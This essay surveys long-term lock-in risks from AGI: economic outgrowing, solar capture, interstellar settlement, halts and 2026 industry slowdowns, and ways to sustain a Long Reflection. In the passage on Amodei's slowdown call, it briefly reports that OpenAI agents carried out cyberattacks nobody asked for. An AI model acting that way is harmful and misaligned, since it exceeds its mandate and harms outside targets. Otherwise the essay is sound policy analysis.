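A country might get rid of its rivals without fighting them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could make all others economically irrelevant. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, and two that grow at the same rate stay the same size relative to each other. AGI might change this by letting an economy turn its output into more workers (AI systems and robots), which would produce still more output. Its growth rate could then rise as it got bigger.

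Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. The percentage growth rate of an economy that follows it is proportional to its output. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and the two neither trade nor copy each other's inventions.

| Growth in the leader's output | Leader's share of world output |
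|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 10-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 98% |
| 1,000-fold | 99.8% |

By the time the leader's output has grown 100-fold, its rival's has not quite tripled. The formula can hold only for a while, because it eventually predicts infinite output. Also, most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

Trade makes the leader's task harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow on its own, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already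 produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden break in trade would hurt the leader too. Davidson imagines output falling to a third everywhere, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If the leader's economy then doubled at least once a year, it would recover quickly. Members of a bloc might also hesitate to outgrow everyone else, because some of them could be left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

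Davidson's main reason for doubt is that rivals can copy an invention much more cheaply than the leader can develop it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it built on American training methods. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. For example, their systems might teach German workers to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if democracies try to leave authoritarian states behind, or if a small group takes over the leading country in a coup.

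A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected secrets to become easier to keep once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought a lead of years or even months might then be enough for a small nation. This would help protect research secrets, but it would do less to stop foreign engineers from taking apart a robot they had bought. A country that refused to sell robots would give up much of the profit from inventing them.

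### How solar energy could make a lead permanent

A lead based on better technology should eventually disappear, because others will catch up once the leader has invented nearly everything useful. Energy from space could let the leader stay ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth, so even a thousandth of the total would be more than a million times the sunlight that falls on the planet.

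Davidson thinks a fair-looking division of resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose two blocs have equal land, factories and raw materials, but one has nine times the output because its technology is better. If nothing else happens, the gap closes when the other bloc learns the same methods, and each then produces half of the total. But suppose both start collecting solar energy in space while the gap is at its widest, and each takes a share in proportion to its output. The leader gets 90% of the sunlight. When the other bloc catches up in technology, it still has only 10% of the energy, and its half of the Earth's resources adds little by comparison.

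The leader could gain even more if an early start brought a disproportionate share. Davidson leaves open whether it would, but the forum writer on space governance thinks it likely, because a swarm of solar collectors can power its own expansion. In one of the writer's models, the collectors' area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Collectors built earlier and closer to the Sun might also shade those of latecomers.

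Other forum users doubted that anyone could get such a head start. One thought that current space-mining research was as far from what would be needed as a medieval blacksmith's work is from a modern battery factory, and that closing the gap would take a project larger than the Apollo programme, which no one could hide. Another pointed out that any state with self-copying factories would already be using them on Earth, so its rivals would not wait years to respond. Both points make a surprise seizure less likely, but they matter little if one country already dominates the Earth and does not need surprise.

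The law would not clearly stop it either. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

### Earth, the Sun, then the galaxy

The forum writer combines these possibilities into a three-stage competition for the resources of the Earth, then the solar system, then the galaxy. The writer guesses that the contest for the Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the solar system about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the galactic stage to determine.

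The writer imagines two rivals to explain why capturing the Sun's energy comes before settling other stars. One uses lasers to push a craft towards Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and plans to build solar collectors there. The other builds collectors around the Sun. The second rival soon has far more energy and can block the lasers meant to slow the craft down, so it flies past its target.

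The energy needed for fast probes supports this order. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a 35-tonne probe leaving at half the speed of light would have about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what the whole world now uses in nine or ten months. A group would find it very hard to launch many of these without first collecting energy in space. But at a twentieth of the speed of light, the same probe would need less than a hundredth of the energy, though it would take 85 years to reach the nearest star. A group with modest resources that was willing to wait might therefore leave before anyone controlled the Sun.

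The writer also gives the last contest little weight because many competing groups would prevent any one of them from fixing the galaxy's future. This is true if lock-in means that a single set of values wins. But the writer is also about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, because scattered civilisations could no longer plan together. If the ability to decide together is an important feature of the future, losing it for good is lock-in too. The guess of 70% and 30% leaves this out, so it understates how much settlement matters for a Long Reflection.

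### Could settlers take the reflection with them?

Settlement might not end the reflection. MacAskill suggests that countries could sign AGI-enforced treaties if each could verify that the others' military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. The same systems could travel with settlers and hold them to common rules until the reflection was over, much like the surveillance Forethought proposes aboard each craft. The probes MacAskill describes would also build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. He notes that fixed borders are not lock-in by themselves, because people can still change their minds when they hear ideas from elsewhere.

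Binding rules work without any communication, since each settlement carries its own copy. A shared discussion needs replies.

| Distance between settlements, in light-years | Time for a message and its reply | Exchanges in 10,000 years | Exchanges in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 8.5 years | 1,176 | 118,000 |
| 50 | 100 years | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 5 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 years | none | 5 |

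People on neighbouring stars could take part in a reflection of 10,000 years much as scholars once did by letter. People on opposite sides of the galaxy could exchange messages only five times in a million years, so distant settlements would in practice hold separate reflections and compare their conclusions at the end. That could be useful, because independent agreement would be better evidence than agreement among people who had been in contact throughout. But someone would then have to settle any disagreement between civilisations that had been apart for longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

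This plan can tolerate some value drift. If each of a billion settlements has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the rules, about 1,000 will do so. As long as the others can defend themselves, the reflection loses only a millionth of its participants. The exception is a disaster that one settlement could inflict on all the rest. Each settlement's risk of ever causing one would have to be below about one in 100 billion for there to be a 99% chance that none did. These figures assume that settlements fail independently, but those with copies of the same AI system might all fail in the same way.

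The plan makes settlement less dangerous by moving the decisive choice to before the first probe leaves. By then, somebody must have written the rules, chosen which of them later generations may change, and built the AI systems that enforce them. If one country does this alone, settlers may carry that country's values even though the process is described as shared.

### How large is settlement's share?

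A simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens before the first launch. Let *a* be the chance that somebody fixes the key features of the future before then, and *s* the chance that settlement fixes them if nobody already has. Nobody knows the true values, so the calculation is only an illustration. The total chance of lock-in is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and settlement's share of it is (1 − *a*)*s* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*].

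| Chance *a* of lock-in before launch | Settlement's share if *s* = 0.3 | If *s* = 0.6 | If *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 84% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 58% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 20% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Settlement accounts for more than half of the total only when *a* is below *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 0.375 when *s* is 0.6. If *a* is above one half, settlement can't be the main source of lock-in, whatever the value of *s*. Binding rules would lower *s* if they kept the future open, but would raise *a* if they imposed one group's values.

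The arguments above make a very low *a* hard to defend, because fast launches need a lot of energy and AGI would offer several earlier ways to take control. But they don't justify the forum writer's near-certainty, because copying might keep several powers competitive and slow probes might leave early.

We can already collect some of the evidence that would help. The time rivals take to match the leading AI systems directly measures how fast technology spreads, and *a* should rise if that time grows from months to years. *a* should also rise if one country or close alliance gains well over half of world output and stops selling its best technology, or if robot factories can double their number in weeks. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. A binding agreement on how to share the Sun's energy, signed before anyone could collect much of it, would lower *a*. So would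 proof that several countries could inspect one another's military AI systems.

The length of the wait between AGI and the first launch also matters. Suppose that after AGI arrives there is a 2% chance each year that somebody locks in the future from Earth. If the first launch comes ten years later, *a* is about 18%, and with *s* at 0.6, settlement's share is 73%. If a ban delays the first launch until a century after AGI, *a* rises to 87% and settlement's share falls to 8%, but the total chance of lock-in rises from 67% to 95%. The ban would prevent hasty settlement but give would-be rulers on Earth another ninety years to succeed. To improve on an early launch, it would have to come with measures that cut the yearly risk on Earth, or people would have to use the wait to make settlement much safer.

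## Could irreversible steps be held back long enough to reflect first?

A ban on interstellar launches would achieve little if somebody used the extra time to take control of the Earth. One response is to delay AGI and whole-brain emulation until people have reflected more. Another is to let both arrive and forbid only their irreversible uses. The first would stop whole fields of research and the second only a short list of acts, so they need different enforcement and face different objections.

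### The case for halting AI

Barnett and Scher, researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for an international halt to dangerous AI work. They expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it soon, because nobody knows how to control it. They want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop this work worldwide whenever governments decide to. Governments would have to find the specialised chips that advanced AI runs on, check what people were using them for, and plan for emergencies. The halt would follow once there was the political will, and last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which Barnett and Scher say might take decades.

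They compare the halt with three alternatives: an American national project to win the race, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate the halt's risk of loss of control, misuse and war as low, but its risk of bad lock-in as medium. Light regulation and the standoff get the same lock-in rating, and only the national project gets a worse one. The halt's medium rating seems right. While it lasted, a halt would stop AGI from locking in the future, but a body able to police every large computer for decades might lock in the future itself.

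A long halt would also need a rule for emulation, because a country that ran a few emulated engineers at high speed might restart the race.

### What people asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need the option to gain time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

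Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not want to halt training. He also opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express'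 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The heads of several rival companies supported Amodei, but governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found that policymakers around the world were struggling to agree. The White House did later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators.

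By November the United States and China were again competing openly over AI. On the 15th, the United States and nine partners signed a pact to protect their AI supply chains (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The same day, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". Measures like these may lengthen an American lead, which would give American companies more room to slow down, but they also make it harder to negotiate a halt that both countries would keep.

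Some companies slowed down without waiting for governments. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic on 30 November and also called for legislation, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to details quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

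Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggested a law making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, went further in one respect by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Society could relax these limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Of the companies' positions, this came closest to the Long Reflection's rule, because it would delay a permanent step until people were confident about taking it.

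Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also notes that companies might break competition law by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. Outside evaluators could settle the factual part of this complaint, but the company would still decide when to resume.

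### Months against centuries

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated what these measures would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects the six-week delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The table gives his median estimates for the first three measures. For the two waiting periods, the milestone is the full automation of AI research. The last two rows show how much time Amodei hoped to gain and how much Barnett and Scher hoped to gain, taking 30 years as an example of "decades".

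| Measure | Time gained | Share of a 500-year reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days | 0.001% |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | about 2 weeks | 0.008% |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 0.03% |
| Amodei's hope for pacing | 1 to 2 years | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| A halt of 30 years | 30 years | 6% |

Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

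How long one country could wait without an agreement depends on its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so they would slow down too. The United States could therefore probably wait some months without falling behind, but waiting decades would require an agreement that both countries could verify.

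None of the company measures was meant to provide time for a Long Reflection. Amodei wants a year or two to make AI safer, which is part of Ord's first phase. That time could still matter a great deal for the Long Reflection, Ord's second phase, if people also used it to decide who may command AGI and which decisions should stay open. But no one should expect a year or two to be enough to settle what is valuable.

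### Forbidding only a few acts

The narrower proposal requires much less of those who agree to it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that any new law or treaty on space could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Countries could also restrict large claims on resources inside the solar system. The rules could take effect only once an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

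He thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition, because few officials expect rapid expansion into space within the next 10 to 30 years. Governments would give up almost nothing by agreeing to it today, so their support is untested, and they may change their minds once they could profit from breaking it.

Most routes to lock-in do not involve leaving the Earth, so the list would have to include a few other acts, such as using AGI to enforce a constitution that nobody can amend, or creating large populations of minds that can't change their values. MacAskill's suggestion that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them would help with the first. But each addition to the list makes the proposal more like the general halt that its critics attack.

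### Small changes that add up

Hanson's main objection, on his blog Overcoming Bias, is that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. For example, no one decided that a whole country should depend on driving, but its cities were built around cars, and almost no one would pay what it would cost to rebuild them now. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far closer supervision of everyday life than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

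Ord replies that security needs only the few binding international rules required to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. MichaelA explained that the Long Reflection was never meant to forbid every lasting change. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important actions. A ban on interstellar launches fits that description, so most of his objection doesn't apply to it.

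A narrow rule does not fully escape Hanson's objection. Ord's examples of steps that should wait include genetic improvement and letting people adopt many new biological forms. Inspectors could look for a launch, which is a single act, but genetic improvement would happen through millions of minor, private decisions by parents and doctors. Postponing it would require just the kind of supervision Hanson fears. The rule can stay narrow only if it allows changes like this during the reflection.

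After 500 years of small changes, the people who made the final decision might have different bodies, families and loyalties from those who began the inquiry, even if no one had broken a rule. That may be acceptable, because they could still decide what to do with the galaxies, but the changes would already have settled some of the questions Ord wanted to reserve.

### Decisions that security itself requires

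Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* objects to the order of the phases. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that creating either is the kind of decision the Long Reflection is supposed to examine. Enhancement raises the same problem. MacAskill hoped that people with improved minds would do some of the thinking, but whether to improve human minds is one of the questions they would be considering.

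Stocker also doubts that people would put up with the wait. A 10,000-year reflection would require some 500 generations to give up opportunities for the sake of people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids. Very long lives would help, since the participants might then live to see the end, but extending lives that far is also a decision that should be left to the reflection. He considers whether huge computers could finish the work in days, which would remove most of the temptation to abandon it. But somebody would have to build those computers first, and could make disastrous mistakes in the process.

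Ord's answer is to make a few commitments that are hard to overturn but not absolute. This works for a treaty, because its members can amend it or leave. It works less well for a monopoly of force, because a state that alone had nuclear weapons or controlled superintelligence could refuse to give them up, whatever the treaty said.

The narrower proposal avoids part of this problem because it does not require anyone to eliminate existential risk first. States could agree on a launch ban now and keep working to reduce the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons. But by the time the ban mattered, AGI would probably exist, and its builders would have made the decision that worries Stocker most. No rule about later uses can undo that decision. The narrower proposal does less to answer this objection than any other objection to a long halt.

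### Would a protected society think worse?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a long halt could damage the thinking it was meant to protect. In war and trade, groups that misunderstand the world lose battles or money. If a reflecting society had no wars, little growth and nowhere to expand, people could believe whatever was pleasant or popular with few consequences. The critic compared this with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which largely closed itself to the outside world and, as far as the critic knew, produced no great advance. Stagnation would also make people compete over a fixed amount of wealth, giving them a strong motive to invent moral arguments for why they deserved a larger share. A society full of such arguments might be worse at moral philosophy than a busy commercial one.

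Competition mainly tests whether beliefs help people win. Slave-owning societies flourished for thousands of years, so Aristotle could not have learned from their success that slavery was wrong. If groups competed without limits for the galaxy, those that cared most about expansion would tend to spread furthest, whether or not their lives were worth living. Restraining competition would mean losing the test it provides, which is a real drawback, but unrestrained competition could be worse and would be much harder to correct.

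The narrower proposal would also leave plenty of room for growth. The world would have to double its energy use about 44 times to consume the Sun's entire output. At 2% growth a year, that would take about 1,500 years, so a reflection lasting centuries need not cause stagnation. But if AGI allowed energy use to double every year, the world would reach that limit in about 44 years. A long launch ban would then produce the conditions the critic describes, and sooner if treaties also restricted solar energy. A society in that position would need other ways to test its ideas, such as open scientific competition and the freedom to move between communities that live by different rules.

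### Two hundred actors who could break the rule

Suppose 200 states, companies or other groups could each take a forbidden step, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over ten years it is 86%. To keep the total risk to 1% over a century, each actor's yearly chance would have to be about one in two million. The table shows the limit for other numbers of actors and periods.

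| Capable actors | Yearly limit per actor for 100 years | For 500 years | For 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million |
| 20 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 5 million |

No government is that dependable, so a ban would have to rely on stopping attempts. If the 200 actors each kept their 0.1% annual chance of trying, there would be about 20 attempts in a century. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, inspectors could miss no more than about one attempt in 2,000. A secret AI project may take months and need a large data centre, which gives inspectors some time to find it, but they would have to stop a fast probe before it launched.

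Stocker thinks the reflection would collapse if every group knew the others were tempted to break the rule against irreversible steps. A group that expects another to break the rule has less reason to wait, so it becomes more likely to break the rule itself, which makes the others more suspicious. Whether this happens depends on how many others each group has to trust. Suppose a group assigns a value of 100 to a completed reflection, 60 to breaking the rule first, and 0 to another group breaking it first. It should wait only if it sees more than a 60% chance that no other group will break the rule. With 200 independent groups, each of the other 199 would need about a 99.7% chance of keeping the rule for the whole period, compared with about 88% for each of the other four if there were only five groups.

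If inspectors also stopped nine attempts in ten and a failed attempt gained nothing, an attempt would be worth only 6, and waiting would make sense unless someone else seemed almost certain to breach the agreement successfully. Stocker's spiral is therefore a danger for an agreement without inspectors, but self-interest does not make it inevitable.

The 18% figure assumes that the 200 actors decide independently, which they probably would not. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week one company holds back, its rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. One company's decision to cut corners can therefore lead others to do the same.

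Shared incentives make most years safer and a few much worse. Suppose each actor's chance of defecting is only 0.01% in a normal year but about 9% in a crisis, and one year in a hundred is a crisis. The average is still about 0.1%, but the yearly chance of a breach falls from 18% to about 3%. In a crisis year, however, about 18 of the 200 actors would defect at once, and inspectors who could stop one of them might not stop 18. The chance of at least one crisis year in a century is 63%. One advantage of shared causes is that a single reform can reduce everyone's temptation together. If states agreed that arriving first at a star would give no right to own it, a cheaper rocket would no longer tempt them all to launch.

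Reducing the number of capable actors also helps, and for AI it is possible now. The chip industry depends on essential supplies from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so a few governments could prevent most others from building frontier AI. But each remaining actor would then be more powerful. If only one government remained, nobody could stop it from breaking the rule or using its position to lock in its own values. A handful of actors who can inspect and restrain one another looks safer than either one actor or 200.

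MacAskill is fairly optimistic that rivals can restrain each other, at least on the pace of AI. Leaders who already hold power have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and might cost them their position. Their spies would probably notice if the other side sped up, so each side could respond in kind, and repeated contests favour cooperation. The United States could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations a year for as long as China did the same. He worries that very rapid AI progress could let a side that cheated get far ahead before anyone responded. The worry is even stronger for interstellar launches, because the other side may never get a chance to respond.

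### Who decides that the reflection is over?

Hanson and Stocker fear that a Long Reflection would never end. People who grew up in a world of endless discussion might come to see it as the proper way to live. Hanson adds that if ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. Japan's long isolation ended partly because the United States sent warships to demand trade. A reflecting world would have no outsiders to force a change, so the rules for ending the period would have to work without outside pressure. Under a narrow ban, people would stay used to change in general, but they could still come to treat the ban as sacred.

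A fixed end date is the simplest rule. Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. But nobody knows how long the inquiry will take, and a known date would give every group a reason to spend the final years building launchers instead of thinking, since whoever had the largest fleet on that day would benefit most. MacAskill mentions that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would suit a society of fast digital minds. But the owner of most of the world's computers could then hasten the end by running them at full speed, or delay it by leaving them idle.

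Renewal votes let people respond to what they have learned, and can also make an agreement easier to join. The United States and its partners created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms came into force four years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade other countries to take part.

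Frequent votes make a long reflection unlikely, though. If people had to renew a ban every 20 years, keeping it for 500 years would take 25 successful votes. Even with a 95% chance of winning each one, the ban would have only a 28% chance of lasting. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, each vote would need a 99.9% chance of success.

What happens if a vote fails matters as much as how often people vote. If renewing the ban requires a large majority, a minority that wants to launch can end it, but if ending it requires a large majority, Hanson's small group can keep it forever. One remedy is to lower the threshold for ending the ban over time, for example from 80% of the vote in the first century to 70% in the second, 60% in the third and a simple majority after that. A minority could then delay the end of the ban but not prevent it. Someone could still capture the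 vote by copying emulated supporters or controlling the AI advisers that voters rely on.

A third approach is to continue the reflection until people stop changing their minds. Researchers might ask a large sample the same moral questions every decade, and recommend ending the reflection when hardly anyone's answers had changed for a century. This ties the reflection's length to its purpose, but a government could meet the target most quickly by suppressing new arguments, and a faction that wanted to prolong the reflection could tell its members to keep changing their answers. A better test would let critics of the prevailing view choose the strongest arguments against it, show them to a random group, and see whether anyone changed their mind. But whoever chose the critics would have great influence over the result.

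Reflection might also end without agreement, so people would need a fallback. They could agree in advance to divide the available resources among groups with different values. This would reassure those who fear endless talks, but it would give any group promised a large share a reason to make the talks fail. A group promised 30% of the galaxies, for example, would reject any consensus it valued less than that.

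The formula for the shares would be another target. Population-based shares would reward whoever made the most copies of themselves, and shares based on economic output would favour whichever country was ahead at the time. Equal shares for everyone alive on some past date would be hard to inflate, but after a few centuries they would exclude nearly all biological people unless medicine had stopped ageing or the shares passed to descendants.

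The inspectors' powers should have an expiry date separate from the ban's. If the ban ended but a worldwide force of loyal AI inspectors remained, whoever commanded it would decide who could launch. If the inspectors' powers expired first, countries would have to agree on how to replace them before anyone could exploit the gap. Staggering the terms of inspectors from different countries would prevent them from all leaving, or all refusing to leave, on the same day.

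## How could reflection continue while the transitions happen?

Inspectors, renewal votes and an agreed end date would be hard to arrange while the world is adapting to AGI. Several writers have instead looked for ways to keep reflecting during the transitions, without finishing first or setting aside a separate phase. Their plans differ most in who does the thinking and in what must already exist when AGI or emulation arrives.

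### Letting AI agents do the competing

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation meant working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition included making money and fighting elections and wars. He feared that competition would spoil deliberation, because it rewards people for changing themselves in whatever ways help them win and for handing decisions to whichever AI is available first. Pausing competition would solve this, but everyone would have to stop building up their economies as well as their armies, since either could give someone an advantage later.

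In Christiano's alternative, AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people reflect. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future, and neither trusts the other to stop competing. Each gives their money to an AI system and tells it to invest, protect them and keep their options open. Alice and Bob then talk, study and raise children at an ordinary human pace. When Alice knows what she wants, she tells her system how to spend what it has gathered. If the two systems are equally good, she ends up with about the same share of the world's resources whether she takes five years to decide or thirty.

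On the first day, continued reflection requires AI systems that do what their owners want and compete as well as systems that don't. Even a small handicap matters when growth is fast. If Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, Bob's might double every year while Alice's grows by 90% because she checks her system's decisions. Her share of their combined wealth would then fall from half to 37% after ten years and 18% after thirty. People also need to own something at the start. Someone who lives on wages has little for an AI system to invest once AGI can do her job.

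Christiano expected technology to approach its limits within 50 to 100 years, and perhaps much sooner. He still pictured many people alive today leading recognisable lives and changing themselves slowly and carefully, because they would decide what the AI systems should eventually do. He imagined this deliberation lasting at least ten years, perhaps a generation, though he admitted to a commenter that even this might be unrealistic. Decoupling would therefore provide much less calendar time than the centuries Ord wanted.

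The plan is weakest against persuasion. People need to talk to others to think well, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. If Bob makes himself smarter first, he can use his advantage to persuade Alice, so she has a reason to rush her own enhancement too. An AI system that faithfully does what Alice wants can't easily help when Bob is trying to change what she wants. The two could think alone, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and after decades apart either might have become hostile.

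Alice may also find it hard to stay out of the competition. One commenter pointed out that in a strange enough situation, her AI system could not infer what she wanted and would have to ask. It might ask, for example, whether she would accept constant monitoring of her conversations in return for protection from manipulation. She would then have to deliberate as fast as the conflict required.

Agreements are also harder to reach once one side is ahead. Before the competition begins, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will win, so both would gladly promise to treat the loser decently. Once Bob's AI system is far ahead, he has little reason to make that promise. Christiano suggested a minimal early agreement, such as dividing resources later according to a careful prediction of what the two would have agreed to before they knew the result. They would still have to reach this agreement quickly,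 although they had wanted decades to think.

### Do people think well without competition?

Wei Dai doubted that people would use the time well. Like the critic who compared a long halt to Tokugawa Japan, he feared that reasoning would decay without competition. He argued that today's standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment, and spread largely through conquest or because other societies adopted them to keep up. In his view, such standards drift at random, as fashions do, because people adopt beliefs partly to show loyalty or intelligence. He thought competition had so far favoured the groups that happened upon useful standards.

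Christiano shared some of this worry, because people who never thought about their resources, or whose communities reasoned badly, would no longer lose influence to others. He hoped to keep safer forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. But he saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck.

Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the avoidable loss, so by his figures, removing competition would lose about 5% of potential value. Dai expected humanity to lose more than half of potential value through bad deliberation. Both estimates are guesses, and they differ mostly because Christiano and Dai disagree about whether people eventually recover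 from bad ideas.

Christiano mainly feared that people would use AI to bind themselves to a bad idea before recovering from it, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. That restriction looks worthwhile whether Christiano or Dai is right, because it keeps mistakes correctable however common they are. But it would not help a society that never noticed its mistakes, which is the case Dai had in mind.

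### Reflection without an end date

Decoupling still assumes that people will one day reach a conclusion. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches how to improve the long-term future, suggested aiming for a lasting condition he called good reflective governance, in which a civilisation makes decisions well enough to find and correct its own mistakes. He avoided the term "Long Reflection" because reflection might never be a distinct phase. It could continue into the far future, with people taking up new questions, some of them local, as they arose.

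His argument starts from the limits of foresight. Detailed plans usually reach less than twenty years ahead, and people can hardly predict the effects of their actions beyond a thousand years, or perhaps much sooner. The exceptions are conditions that sustain themselves, which he called basins of attraction because a society that enters one tends to stay there. Extinction is one. Good reflective governance may be another, since people who decide things well would want their successors to decide at least as well, and would repair their procedures to ensure this.

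Whether this works depends on how quickly a society improves. As with existential risk, the chance of a permanent mistake has to keep falling. If it were 5% in the first century and halved every century afterwards, the total chance over all time would be less than 10%.

Cotton-Barratt did not think anyone could yet list what a society needs on the first day. He worried more about leaving out something essential than about including too much, because a good process can discard what it doesn't need. But a bad ingredient could distort everything else. He therefore advised against committing to a particular design soon. In the meantime, he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action, and study what good reflective governance might look like.

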